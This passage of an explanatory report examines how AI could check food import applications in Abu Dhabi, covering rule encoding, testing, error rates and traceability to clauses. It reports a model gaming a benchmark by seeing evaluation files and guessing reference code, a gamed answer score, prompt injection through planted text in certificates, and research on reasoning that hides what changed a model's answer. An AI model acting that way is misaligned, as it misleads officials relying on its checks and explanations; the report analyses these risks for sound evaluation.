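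That is a poor result, especially since about 90% of the official rules contain a single condition. But Graus had turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so repeating the test would probably produce a higher score. The comparison of prompts is more likely to hold for newer models. Telling the model which questions the program should ask and which results it could return made the generated versions 37–54% more similar in structure to the official ones. Labelling the actors and actions in the legal text helped much less. For food imports, this suggests that ADAFSA's staff should decide which facts an application supplies before a model drafts any code.

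Some of the higher scores in this field measure only whether code is well formed. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote from French tax law was syntactically valid, meaning that a compiler could read it. A compiler could also read code that misstates a regulation, such as a shelf-life rule with the comparison sign reversed.

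Bae's results, from November 2026, are a better guide to what models can do now. Given exactly the provisions it needed, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote programs that agreed with Bae's own hand-written encoding 98.9% of the time, across 10,901 yearly decisions about listed companies. With no legal text at all, agreement was still 93.9%, presumably because the model had learned much of the law in training. But among companies that the addendum covered, agreement for individual programs ranged from 73.5% to 100%, even with the right provisions. Current models can evidently code a short numerical rule, but one draft isn't reliable enough when a transitional clause is involved.

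### Test cases and past decisions

A test case is a set of facts with the expected answer. For the earlier rule that imported honey needs a health certificate issued no more than 60 days before arrival, obvious tests are a certificate that is 60 days old, one that is 61 days old, and a missing one. A less obvious test is a certificate dated three days after the honey arrived. A program that only subtracts the dates gets −3, which is below 60, and wrongly accepts the certificate.

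A model can write many test cases with little effort. But if it misread the clause when it wrote the code, its expected answers will contain the same mistake and the code will pass. The expected answers should come from an official who knows the rule, or from past decisions. The Georgetown team had no test cases from policy experts, so it had to judge the programs mostly by inspection.

The team also needs to hide the tests from the model that drafts the code. Bae discarded a first round of programs after names of evaluation files turned up in 33 of its 78 logs. In that round, the model gave the correct revenue limit every time without being given any legal text. After Bae isolated the model, it was right 60% of the time on the same cases. In a later run on German hospital rules, a model's working notes included a guess at "the benchmark author's reference code". A model that writes code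 to match an expected answer may produce code that passes the tests but fails on new applications.

ADAFSA presumably has years of import decisions to draw on. Its staff could run the facts of old applications through the encoded rules and investigate every difference. A difference may come from an error in the code, a mistake by the official, a fact the official knew that isn't in the file, or a later change in the law. If ADAFSA approved most past applications, the records will contain few cases that test the rarer grounds for refusal, so the team will have to invent some.

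Bae's experiment shows why such records are worth the trouble. The model's programs matched Bae's encoding 98.9% of the time, so a test against that encoding alone would have made them look almost perfect. They matched the status that companies had actually reported only 89.0% of the time, and Bae's own encoding did about as well, at 89.1%. In a sample of 60 mismatches, about a third pointed to ownership rules that the encoding left out, and about a quarter to a grace period that had begun before the data did.

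But records can't settle what a law means. The Korean addendum doesn't make clear whether a company that loses its protected status in 2018 then gets a further three-year grace period, and Bae found no official interpretation or court decision that does. The two readings give different answers for 189 company reports. Of these, 130 fit the reading without a further grace period and 59 fit the reading with one. Companies assess their own status, so some of these reports may be wrong. The split was nearly even until Bae corrected errors in the labels extracted from the reports, though the errors affected only about 2% of the whole set.

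### Review by lawyers and subject officials

Lawyers can check whether the code follows the text. Officials who handle applications know details the text omits, such as how inspectors decide whether a vacuum-packed fish counts as chilled. Both groups need to see where the drafter made a choice. The OECD proposes keeping elements that require interpretation or discretion visible in the encoded version, so that nobody silently turns them into fixed conditions.

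Reviewing code matters more than reviewing a single decision because an error in the code can affect every case the program handles. Australia's "robodebt" system, which automatically compared welfare recipients' data to find overpayments, contained legal errors. The government raised hundreds of thousands of false debts, and the class action settlement was worth more than A$1.8 billion.

Careful people also disagree about how to encode a law. Bae cites an experiment by Witt and colleagues in which three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act over two weeks in late 2020. Their encodings diverged unless they had first agreed on key terms. In the first week, each assistant worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, including those for research or study and for reporting the news. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours together listing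 the main terms, then separately encoded three other sections. The researchers counted how many terms and rules each pair of assistants had in common, before and after tidying up differences in naming and format.

| Average match between coders | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
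| Rules, after tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

These figures exaggerate the disagreement because they count "if A or B, then C" as different from the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", which together mean the same thing. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the meeting, with three coders and different sections each week.

Some of the differences were legally significant, though. One coder put "research or study" into a single condition, although an Australian court had considered the two activities separately. The Act lists factors to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard, and one of the three coders encoded them as ordinary facts instead of obligations. The coders didn't use a language model, so a government can't avoid this kind of error by going back to human coders. It can reduce such errors by agreeing on a shared glossary first, which Abu Dhabi would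 need anyway if several departments are to use the same format.

### Comparing independent encodings

Double encoding checks rules by having two people or models encode the same provision independently, then having a reviewer look at the cases where the results differ. Vernie and Grabmair (2026) automated much of this in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*. They had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, encode ten provisions of EU law as trees of yes-or-no conditions. Another step matched conditions that meant the same thing across encodings. They then used a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a formula, to search for combinations of facts on which two encodings gave different answers.

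Of the 360 pairs of encodings, 304 overlapped enough to compare, and about half of those disagreed on at least one combination of facts. Pairs that shared most of their structure disagreed about as often as the rest, so a reviewer who compares only structure would miss many conflicts. The researchers had chosen complex provisions and supplied no definitions, guidance or case law. Simple food rules should produce fewer conflicts, and newer models may too.

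The solver's raw output is a long list of true and false values, so a language model turned 148 representative cases into short stories that a lawyer could judge. One concerned a system that infers people's race from their faces for the police. Four encodings of the EU's AI Act prohibited the system and four allowed it, depending on whether an exception for law enforcement stands alone or covers only lawfully acquired data. The European Commission and civil society groups also disagree about how to read the clause. Another case, about a gym contract, exposed a plain mistake by the model Kimi K2.5, which had required two conditions where either was enough.

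The gym case also showed that the method can miss errors that both models make. Kimi and a second model, GLM-5.1, had both treated a legal presumption as a complete definition. Where this error led them to the same answer, the solver found no difference to report. Models trained on similar text may share many such errors. Pairing a model with a human coder would probably catch more of them than pairing two models, but it would cost more.

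Translating the code back into prose is a check that takes less work. A person or a separate model describes what the code does, and a lawyer compares the description with the regulation. This should expose a missing exception or a reversed comparison. The translator must see only the code, because a model that also has the regulation may describe what the code ought to do. Vernie and Grabmair did not test whether their model's stories matched the solver's cases, so this step also needs checking.

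An accurate translation of a program can still hide a gap. The faulty honey program would be translated as "reject if there is no certificate, or if the certificate was issued more than 60 days before arrival". A lawyer would probably approve that, since it reads almost exactly like the rule. Only a concrete case would reveal that the program doesn't reject a certificate dated after arrival.

### Repeating the work after an amendment

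An amendment often consists of instructions, such as replacing a phrase in one article and deleting another article. Someone has to apply these instructions to the existing text before the new rule can be encoded. Bae cites a 2025 study of German statutes in which language models produced exactly the right text for only half of single amendment steps. Newer models are probably better at this, but an official consolidated text would remove the problem.

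The team then has to find every rule that depends on the changed provision, encode the new version and run all the tests again. It also has to keep the old version, since the amendment may not apply to shipments already on their way. Always using the latest document can cause errors. The US tax authority issues each year's income tax amounts the previous autumn, so a program that does this will apply next year's amounts at the end of this year. In Bae's tests, using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of the returns. In Korea, by contrast, applying the 2025 revenue limits to all the earlier years barely changed how well the size test matched the companies' reports. The transitional rules had a larger effect.

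Asking a model to rewrite the whole program after each amendment also risks altering rules that the legislator left alone. The solver comparison could help detect such changes. Vernie and Grabmair suggest using it on a statute before and after an amendment to discover unintended consequences. If only the shelf-life minimum has changed, every difference between the two versions should involve shelf life.

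### Arabic legal text

Abu Dhabi's regulations are in Arabic, often with an English translation. These experiments covered English, Dutch, French, Korean, German and EU texts, but no Arabic law. Bae's survey of tests on finding the version of a law in force on a given date adds Chinese and Thai, but not Arabic. Models that can encode Korean or Dutch rules can probably encode Arabic ones too, but these results don't include an error rate for Arabic rules.

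Arabic texts normally leave out short vowels, so the same written verb can mean "grants" or "is granted". Context usually makes the meaning clear to a reader, but in a rule about who issues a certificate, the wrong reading would assign the duty to the wrong party. Arabic letters also join together and change shape with their position, which makes it harder for software to extract text accurately from scanned pages.

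A model's familiarity with a law may matter more than the law's language. Vernie and Grabmair note that models' training covers EU law unevenly and under-represents recent or specialised material. An emirate's food regulations are more obscure than the EU's data protection law, so a model would have less background knowledge to draw on when a definition is missing.

Encoding from the English translation would avoid some of these problems, but the translator has already interpreted the law, and the Arabic text normally prevails. The translation would be better used for double encoding, in which one team or model works from the Arabic, another works from the English, and reviewers examine the cases where the two programs disagree. Some disagreements would come from coding errors and others from mistakes in the translation.

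### Checks that Abu Dhabi has disclosed

As of early December 2026, Abu Dhabi had not said publicly whether anyone checked the MRG rules by encoding them twice, running them against past ADAFSA decisions or translating them back into prose. It also had not disclosed whether the conversion started from the Arabic or the English text, or who approved the result.

Two announced features could help reveal errors once the system is in use. Officials can compare an assessment with the linked clauses, and they can reject it if it is wrong. According to CairoScene, the AI checks routine cases. If the pilot is limited to those, it should involve fewer contested readings than the experiments did, though a missing transitional clause would also affect routine shipments.

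ADAFSA could answer much of this without releasing any code. The most useful figures would be the number of past applications it tested the encoded rules on and the share where their result matched the official's.

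## How a food import application would be checked

Food normally needs two approvals to enter Abu Dhabi, one for the product and one for each shipment. The official statement describes the pilot only as "focused on food imports", which could mean either. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *ADAFSA launches Food Import and Export Management Information System* (2022) lists seven services on the agency's online system, including company registration, product registration and import requests. Software could help check all three. The import request is the most likely candidate because importers file one for every shipment, but no official has confirmed this.

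### Who issues the rules

Under Federal Law No. 10 of 2015, nobody may import a food for the first time without the approval of the Ministry of Climate Change and Environment (UAE Government, *Federal law on food safety*). The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (26) of 2017* (2017) adds detailed rules and gives the everyday work to a "competent authority" in each emirate, which in Abu Dhabi is ADAFSA. Most technical standards come from the Gulf states' joint standards body, the GSO, according to *FAIRS Country Report Annual* (Hamza, 2025), a US Department of Agriculture guide for exporters.

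| Body | What it issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | The food safety law and the Cabinet resolution | Label information must be in Arabic |
| Ministry of Climate Change and Environment | Product approvals, and import rules for animals, plants and fish | A new food needs approval before its first import |
| Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology, working with the GSO | Technical standards | UAE.S GSO 9:2019 on labelling, UAE.S 150-1:2017 on shelf life |
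| ADAFSA | Abu Dhabi's own import controls | Foods with a higher health risk get more attention |

A 2019 Abu Dhabi law gives ADAFSA the power to issue permits, according to Middle East AI News' *ADAFSA announces UAE AI food security collaboration*. FAOLEX's *Resolution of the Chairman of the Board of Directors* (2020) summarises ADAFSA's main import rules, a 16-article resolution that sorts foods by health risk. A separate ADAFSA resolution covers sampling, according to Food Business Gulf & Middle East's *Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority enhancing food security*.

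Some of the rules depend on documents from outside the UAE. For pesticide residues in rice, the federal standard refers first to the limits in the Codex Alimentarius, the international food code. If Codex has no limit, the EU's may apply, and if the EU has none either, the American one may. A team that encoded only the UAE's text would have the order of the sources without the limits themselves. The federal rules also change, and Arabian Business reports that a new law on agricultural quarantine has replaced one from 1979.

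### What the importer submits

The importer applies to register a product through ZAD, the federal online register of foods, and submits copies of the label and packaging and official evidence for any health claim. Under the Cabinet resolution, the local authority audits the data and sends samples to a laboratory, and the ministry then approves the registration. A 100-gram pack and a 200-gram pack of the same food count as two products.

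For the shipment, a useful guide is ADAFSA's 2021 guideline on kosher food, because most of its import requirements have nothing to do with kosher food. Hamza lists them:

- registration of the product in ZAD
- a health certificate from a government authority in the country of origin
- a packing list
- a religious certificate, in this case a kosher one
- further certificates for special claims, such as "organic"
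- a customs declaration, or a delivery order from the carrier
- the importer's trade licence

In the emirate of Ajman, the government's *Request For A Health Release Certificate For Foodstuffs Shipments In Ajman Port* has a similar list but adds a certificate of origin and laboratory analyses. Meat also needs an original halal slaughter certificate from a UAE-approved body.

### One shipment, step by step

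Suppose an importer wants to sell frozen chicken from the United States in Abu Dhabi's shops. Only the later steps of the check have any basis in the official statement. The earlier steps are inferences from what such a system would have to do.

1. The documents arrive (inferred). Importers already file requests through the emirate's online trade platform, so the pilot probably takes its files from there. The request consists of typed fields, but many of the certificates are probably scans, since the UAE was not using electronic certificates when Hamza wrote in November 2025.

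2. The system extracts the facts (inferred). The health certificate should give the weight, container number, invoice number, date of issue and a statement that the chicken is "fit for human consumption". The halal certificate adds the slaughterhouse and the dates of slaughter, production and expiry. Dates are easy to get wrong. If a food keeps for more than three months, its label may show only a month and year, and the last day of that month counts as the expiry date. "3/2027" therefore means 31 March 2027, and a system that reads it as 1 March takes 30 days off the shelf life. An American certificate dated 04/05/2027 means 5 April to its author but looks like 4 May in the order that UAE labels use.

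3. The system selects the rules (inferred). The choice depends on the food, its origin and its use. Chicken for shops needs an Arabic label, but the same chicken for a hotel kitchen doesn't. If the shipment were a trade sample, it would generally escape the labelling and shelf-life rules, but a limit of 20 kg would apply to poultry. If nobody has recorded the intended use, the system can't make this choice safely.

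4. The system tests each rule (announced in outline, as "routine regulatory compliance assessments"). Many tests would be simple lookups or comparisons, such as whether ZAD lists the product and whether both certificates describe the same shipment. JETRO's *ZAD Portal*, a manual for the register, describes searchable lists of banned foods and approved slaughterhouses. The tests are only reliable if the system uses the current lists.

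5. The system flags gaps (inferred). A good system would return "cannot tell" as well as "met" and "not met". If the halal certificate is missing, the importer may simply have forgotten to attach it.

6. An official receives the file and decides (mostly announced). The statement promises that each assessment will be traceable to its rule, but there is no public example of such a file. A "not met" result need not end in refusal. For a minor breach, the authorities normally issue a warning, and the importer can settle the matter with a letter promising to avoid the mistake in future.

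Some rules would cause trouble at the fourth step. The Cabinet resolution treats food as misleading if its label contains unclear or illegible words, and it prohibits pictures on labels that are contrary to public morals. It also defines five kinds of defective food (spoiled, harmful, adulterated, misleading and unfit) with lists of cases that the ministry or the local authority can add to. To apply those lists fully, the system would need every later decision that added a case.

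The official English translation could also mislead a language model. It uses "nutrition facts label" for any statement, mark or picture on a food package, and even for documents that accompany the food. Without that definition, the model would probably take the phrase to mean the small table of calories and fat, and might then apply a rule about the whole label to that table alone.

### Whether the model or the code applies the rule

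The third and fourth steps could work in two ways. In the first design, a language model determines whether the chicken complies. In the second, the model only fills in a form with facts such as the expiry date and the slaughterhouse number, and ordinary code uses those facts to check compliance.

Both designs fail if the model misreads the expiry date. Code will calculate correctly from the wrong date, and the result will look as authoritative as a correct one. The designs differ mainly in what happens after extraction.

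A model that decides whether an application meets the rules may apply the right rule to one shipment and miss an exception in the next. But it can handle cases nobody programmed. If the health certificate describes beef and the packing list describes chicken, a capable model is likely to detect the mismatch without being told to compare them. It can also assess whether a label is misleading, which ordinary code cannot do.

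Code treats similar shipments the same way, so a mistake in it affects all of them until someone finds it. A consistent mistake does more harm while it lasts than an inconsistent one, but it is easier to detect and correct. The form can also introduce errors. If it requires a slaughter date and has no option for "not stated", the model may supply the production date instead, and the code can't detect the substitution.

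The published measurements come from other areas of law. In the Georgetown trial of 2025, GPT-4o's answers about benefit rules were accurate much more often than they were complete. In a food import check, incomplete answers would mean skipped checks. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models tended to settle questions the text left open, while formal solvers left too many cases undecided. A model checking the chicken application might therefore overlook a missing date, and strict code might send too many files to officials.

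These experiments measured different tasks, so they can't show which design is more accurate. ADAFSA could find out by running the same few thousand past applications through both. A mixture of the two seems best for food imports. Code would handle dates, lists and missing documents, and a model would assess questions such as whether a label is misleading, with its answers clearly marked as opinion.

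### How small errors add up

If a file needs 30 checks, each check is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent of one another, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.99^30, or about 74%. Roughly one file in four would contain at least one error.

| Accuracy of each check | Files with no error in 30 checks |
|---|---|
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.5% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

For 99% of files to be free of errors, the system could make only about one mistake in every 3,000 checks.

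Real errors are not independent. A misread expiry date could cause errors in the shelf-life check, the label check and the comparison with the halal certificate. Shared causes like this concentrate errors in fewer files. With 30 checks per file, each 99% accurate, the share of files without an error could be anywhere from 70%, if no file had more than one error, to 99%, if all 30 checks always failed together.

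The kind of error matters more than the total. Suppose 20 of 1,000 shipments break one rule each, and the system is equally likely to err in either direction. It would miss only about one in 100 real violations, but it would also raise at least one false objection against about 255 of the 980 good shipments. Officials would receive about 275 files with objections, only about 20 of which would contain a real violation. A system that is highly accurate on each check could therefore create a lot of extra work, and officials might get used to dismissing its objections.

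A developer can reduce false objections by telling the system to object only when it is confident, but the system will then miss more violations. The right balance depends on the rule, because approving a label with a badly placed sticker does little harm, while approving chicken from a banned slaughterhouse could make people ill.

### False certificates and planted text

The system can misread a genuine certificate, for example if a stamp covers part of a date. Other certificates may belong to a different shipment, or be altered or forged. Comparing the documents catches careless cases, such as a container number that appears on only one of them. A consistent set of false documents would pass, because the facts on paper would satisfy every rule.

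The reliable way to check a certificate is to ask the authority that issued it. An electronic exchange between governments would make this routine, but according to Hamza, the UAE did not use the international hub for electronic plant health certificates in 2025. ZAD can confirm that the UAE has approved a slaughterhouse, but that doesn't prove the chicken came from there. Officials who check paper by hand have the same problem. Automation could make the problem worse if officials stop looking closely at the scans, but it could help if the system compares each certificate with thousands of earlier ones from the same issuer.

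A language model receives its instructions and the documents as the same kind of text, so a sentence in a document that is worded as an instruction can also influence the result. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A person reading the file might never notice the sentence. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and current models do this better than older ones did, but no known method prevents prompt injection completely.

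The second design limits the damage planted text can do. If the model can only return a date, a weight or a number from a list, planted text can't make it approve the shipment, although it could still make it return a false date. A second, separate reading of important facts would help, as would showing the official the part of the scan each fact came from. The public accounts of MRG don't mention forged documents or planted text.

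### From days to minutes

CairoScene reports that routine approvals that used to take days of manual review "could be processed within minutes and around the clock". This is a prediction about routine approvals in general, not a measured result from the food pilot, and it doesn't specify which part of the process would take minutes.

A review that takes days usually involves much less than a day of work, because the file sits unopened for most of that time. Software can assess an application as soon as it arrives. But an official still has to make the decision, so an application that arrives at 2 a.m. will wait until morning for a decision unless ADAFSA has officials on duty at night.

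Faster paperwork doesn't shorten the other steps. In Dubai, laboratory results for a new product can take up to five working days. If an importer waits two days for a document review and then four for laboratory results, cutting the review to five minutes reduces the total from six days to about four. Inspectors also work set hours. In 2018, ADAFSA's predecessor extended inspection hours at Abu Dhabi's Khalifa Port to 7:00–23:00 every day, according to TradeArabia's *ADFCA's new steps ease transaction for food importers* (2018).

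Abu Dhabi had also shortened the process before MRG, with its 2022 system that let importers clear food before it reached the port. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority launches Golden Food Product List* describes a further scheme. After five compliant shipments in a row, a product can enter with only a document check, without inspection or sampling, if the importer files the request at least 24 hours before arrival. When the ship is still a day away, cutting approval time from five hours to five minutes does not get the food into shops any sooner.

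Neighbouring countries' published times show how much the starting point matters. The Government of Bahrain's *Permit to import food products* gives three working days, whereas Oman Customs lists a two-hour limit for approving one type of permit and another two hours for releasing the goods. These are official targets for different procedures, so they can't substitute for ADAFSA's times.

To judge the claim, an outsider would need three sets of figures:

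- Times before and after the pilot, from a complete application to a decision, for the same kinds of food. The average can hide long delays, so the slowest tenth of cases should be included. So should the applications that officials returned as incomplete.
- Error rates for both wrong approvals and wrong objections. Someone independent would have to recheck a random sample, including files that the system had passed without objection. If 3,000 passed files contained no wrong approvals, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%.
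- Appeals, meaning how many importers challenged a refusal and how many succeeded.

None of these figures had been made public for the pilot by early December 2026. Appeal figures would be the hardest to interpret. The UAE Cabinet's resolution allows an appeal against an order to close a business, but mentions none against the refusal of a shipment. Dubai's import portal lets importers contest a rejected shipment, and ADAFSA may have its own procedure. Even so, an importer of fresh fish may accept a refusal to limit its losses, and nobody would appeal against a mistaken approval.

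### Why start with food imports

Food imports are a sensible first pilot. The applications are repetitive and already online, and many of the rules concern dates, lists and whether documents are present. ADAFSA can start with low-risk foods, since it already sorts imports by risk. FoodNavigator-Asia reported that ADAFSA was also moving all its services to the cloud in 2025, which should make a new system easier to connect.

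Another advantage is that inspectors can catch some of the system's errors when the food arrives, by opening the container, comparing the labels with the application and taking samples. Food on the Golden List, however, skips inspection and sampling. Its applications are probably the easiest to automate, because they need only a document check, but errors in them are also the least likely to be caught before the food is sold. ADAFSA could still inspect a small random share of these shipments to measure how often the document check fails.

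Success with food imports would be little evidence that the system could handle some of the other planned uses. An application for a construction permit may involve drawings, local conditions and objections from neighbours, and the same building rarely comes up twice. HR rules apply to individual employees, whose circumstances may justify an exception that no rule mentions. A food container arrives a few days after the assessment and shows whether it was right, but permit and HR decisions have no comparable check.

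## Linking each assessment to the rule behind it

The official statement in Gulf News promises that each assessment is "traceable to the governing rule", but it does not define "traceable". The word could refer to any of three properties:

- **Citation:** the assessment names a real clause.
- **Support:** the clause, correctly applied to the facts, leads to that result.
- **Cause:** the system reached the result by applying that clause.

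The invented article 12 requires chilled food to arrive with at least half of its shelf life left but exempts food for re-export. A cheese arrives with 50 of its 120 days left, and the importer plans to re-export it. The file also contains a note that ADAFSA refused the importer's last two shipments. The system returns "not met, article 12(1)". The citation is accurate, since article 12(1) exists and concerns shelf life, but it doesn't support the result, because article 12(2) exempts this cheese. If the model returned "not met" because of the note and then looked for a clause that seemed to fit, article 12(1) didn't cause the result either.

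If the cheese is for local sale, Article 12(1) supports the objection, so an official who checks the clause will find nothing wrong. But if the note actually caused the objection, the same importer's next cheese may also draw one, even with 100 days left. Officials who review one file at a time will find this failure hard to detect.

The phrase "governing rule" suggests that the rule at least supports the assessment. CairoScene describes decisions linked to "the clauses behind them", which sounds more like the clauses caused the decisions. Neither account explains how anyone checks the link.

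### What each design can log

Executable rules can log every condition they test. For the cheese intended for local sale, the log might look like this:

```
Article 12(1), version in force on 10 May
  days_total       120     label: made 1 March, expires 29 June
  days_remaining   50      customs record: arrived 10 May
  2 * 50 >= 120    false
Article 12(2)
  for_re_export    false   import request: "local sale"
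Result             not met
```

The log shows what caused the result, since anyone can run the code again and get the same result, or change the remaining days to 60 and watch the result change. But it doesn't show whether the law supports that result. If the programmer reversed the comparison sign, the log would show the wrong test under the heading "Article 12(1)", and if the programmer forgot Article 12(2), the log would simply be shorter. The log also begins with facts that a language model may have read from a scan, so a full trace has to link each fact to the place in the document where the model found it.

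Approvals are harder to trace than objections. One failed condition justifies an objection, but an approval depends on every rule that applies, including any that the system overlooked. Software that runs executable rules can at least list what it tested. If a language model approves a shipment and cites two clauses, an official can't tell whether it checked the others.

When a language model judges the case itself, the search software can record which clauses it passed to the model. Ordinary code can confirm that each cited clause exists and that each quotation matches the official text. These checks take little compute and should catch nearly all invented citations. But the model also generates the explanation, which may not match how it reached the result.

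### Finding the right clause in Abu Dhabi's own rules

A model is unlikely to cite the right clause if the search doesn't find it. Researchers have measured this on the rules of Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), the emirate's financial free zone. The results matter to ADGM because its regulator shares data and models with companies building compliance tools. ADGM warns that misreading a rule could lead to bad business decisions.

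In *RIRAG*, Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built the ObliQA dataset from 40 ADGM documents, about 640,000 words in total. Putting the documents into a standard format took more than 300 hours of work. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote questions from passages that contain obligations, and a smaller model filtered out poor matches, leaving 27,869 questions. ADGM experts checked 991 of them, accepted all 991 as realistic, and marked 87% of the linked passages as relevant.

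The accompanying task, RIRAG, requires a system to find the ten passages most likely to answer a question, then write an answer that covers all the obligations in them. The usual measure of the search is recall at ten, the share of the relevant passages that appear among those ten.

Three later studies tried to improve the search. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) combines keyword search with two models trained on legal and financial text. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) reports that ObliQA's training and test questions came from some of the same documents, which inflates scores, so it separates them by document. *Grounded Answers from Multi-Passage Regulations* (Gokhan and Briscoe, 2025) selects 2,976 questions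 that need at least two passages.

| Test | Keyword search | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Original ObliQA questions (Chasandras and colleagues) | 69.9% | 81.1% |
| Training and test documents kept apart (Deußer and colleagues) | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Questions needing several passages (Gokhan and Briscoe) | 54.9% | 64.0% |

The results on questions that involve several passages matter most for compliance, because a rule and its exception often appear in different places. These results probably understate what the system can do. One published example lists a general rule on reporting by financial institutions as relevant to a question about fund managers, but a system that misses such a passage loses nothing useful. None of the three studies tested a leading model that searches repeatedly or reads whole documents, and such a model would probably do better.

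#### Scoring the answers

The scoring method for written answers, RePASs, combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

E measures how well the passages support each sentence of the answer, C measures how much they contradict it, and O is the share of the passages' obligations that the answer covers. Smaller language models estimate all three. Answers by human experts scored 0.837 on E, 0.260 on C and 1 on O, which gives an overall score of 0.859.

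This score was easy to game. Chasandras and colleagues got 0.947, well above the experts' score, by pasting together the sentences that the scoring model classified as obligations, without answering the question. Their best system that wrote answers scored 0.639.

Deußer and colleagues found a more worrying problem in September 2026 when they asked two small models the ADGM questions without giving them any passages. The models cited nothing and misstated obligations, yet each scored only about 0.01 below its result with the passages. The highest score in their main comparison, 0.735, therefore isn't good evidence of reliable answers. If DGE ever publishes an automated score for traceability, it should also publish the score of a system that had no access to the rules.

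#### Choosing between jurisdictions

ADAFSA's system has to choose between federal and emirate rules, which are often in Arabic, whereas ADGM's rules are in English and come from one authority. *UAE GovTrust Scope Filtering Gains and Routing Failures* (Mihajlovic, 2026) tested a similar choice with 22 short summaries of UAE public services. One question was about a Dubai-registered car at an Abu Dhabi toll gate, where the gate's location determines which rules apply.

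When a filter limited the search to the right jurisdiction, the first result was relevant for 69 of 72 questions, compared with 47 without the filter. But the hand-written program that chose the filter was right on only 2 of 168 questions altered to include rewordings, corrections or irrelevant places. Mihajlovic designed these alterations to exploit known weaknesses, so the result doesn't estimate how often a real system would fail, and a modern language model would probably choose better. If a filter removes the right rule, no later step can cite it. The model may then cite a similar rule from the wrong jurisdiction, and the link to that rule will still work.

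The system also did worse on Arabic questions when the summaries were only in English. Its first result was relevant for 33 of 36 questions with summaries in both languages, but for only 16 with English summaries alone. Fixing a flaw in how the system combined its rankings raised the English-only figure to 28.

### Real clauses that don't support the answer

Commercial legal research tools can cite real sources that don't support their claims. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), mostly at Stanford, put 202 questions about US law to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis had advertised linked citations free of hallucinations, a term that usually means a model's inventions. The researchers also counted false statements about the law and real sources that didn't support the claims attached to them. By this measure, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI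 hallucinated in about 17% of their answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, and GPT-4, working without a legal database, in 43%. Access to real documents clearly helped, but many errors remained that a reader wouldn't catch by checking only that the links worked.

The study tested 2024 versions, and later tools seem better. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, compared three newer legal research tools and ChatGPT in October 2025. The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, while a group of lawyers scored 69%. The two studies used different products and scoring, so we can't tell from them how much the technology improved.

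Regulations spread over several documents are still difficult for AI models. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) tested models on 231 questions about South Korea's research funding rules, which run from a statute down to a staff manual. With an ordinary search system, only 52.6% of the rules that Gemini 3.1 Pro cited were on the reference list for the question. A fixed procedure generated parts of those lists, so some citations outside them may have been defensible.

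When Ju and Lee required Qwen3.6 35B, a smaller model, to list each claim under a particular rule instead of adding citations at the end, its share of correct citations rose from 57% to 68% with the same search method. The format guarantees that every claim has a citation, but the model can still put a claim under the wrong rule. The complexity of the question made a larger difference. On a score combining the correctness and completeness of citations, the same model got 79% on questions that needed a single rule and 35% on the most complex ones. Many food import checks resemble the simple questions, which is encouraging for the pilot.

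### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An official can check whether a clause supports an assessment by reading the clause and the facts. It is harder to check whether the clause caused the assessment, because a language model's explanation may be sensible and still leave out what changed its answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was usually longer than reasoning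 that disclosed it, so detail isn't a sign that an explanation is honest. In an import file, a note about earlier refusals could act as such a hint.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as schools teach it. The answer was right and carrying the one is a valid method, but the model hadn't used it. A model that calculates shelf life could also give a valid explanation that doesn't match how it reached its result.

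Later work is more reassuring about difficult problems. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in August 2025 with hints that took work to use. When the models needed to write out that work, their reasoning almost always revealed the hint. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that the reasoning of most leading models was fairly but not completely informative. These findings may apply least to routine food checks, because a current model can compare two dates without writing anything down, so its written reasons may have little to do with the result. OpenAI has also usually given customers only a summary of its models' reasoning, and it isn't known whether Abu Dhabi gets more.

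A model may also cite a clause but take its result from memory. If it could encode a rule without seeing the text, as a model did in Bae's Korean experiment, it may not rely on the clause it receives. This does no harm until the rule changes. If the regulator raised the minimum remaining shelf life in article 12 from half to two-thirds, a model might apply the old limit from memory, pass a cheese with 60% of its shelf life left, and cite the new article.

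ADAFSA could test for such problems without relying on the system's explanations. If the system flags a cheese because it has 50 days left, staff can change the figure to 70 and run the file again, and the flag should disappear. They can also restore the 50 days and remove the importer's name and history, which should change nothing. A model's answers can vary between runs, so staff would need to run each version several times. Testing every application this way would be too slow, but testing a few hundred would reveal a common problem.

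### What an applicant needs to contest a result

An importer who disputes a refusal has to find the step that went wrong. The record needs at least four things:

| Record | Example | What the importer could challenge |
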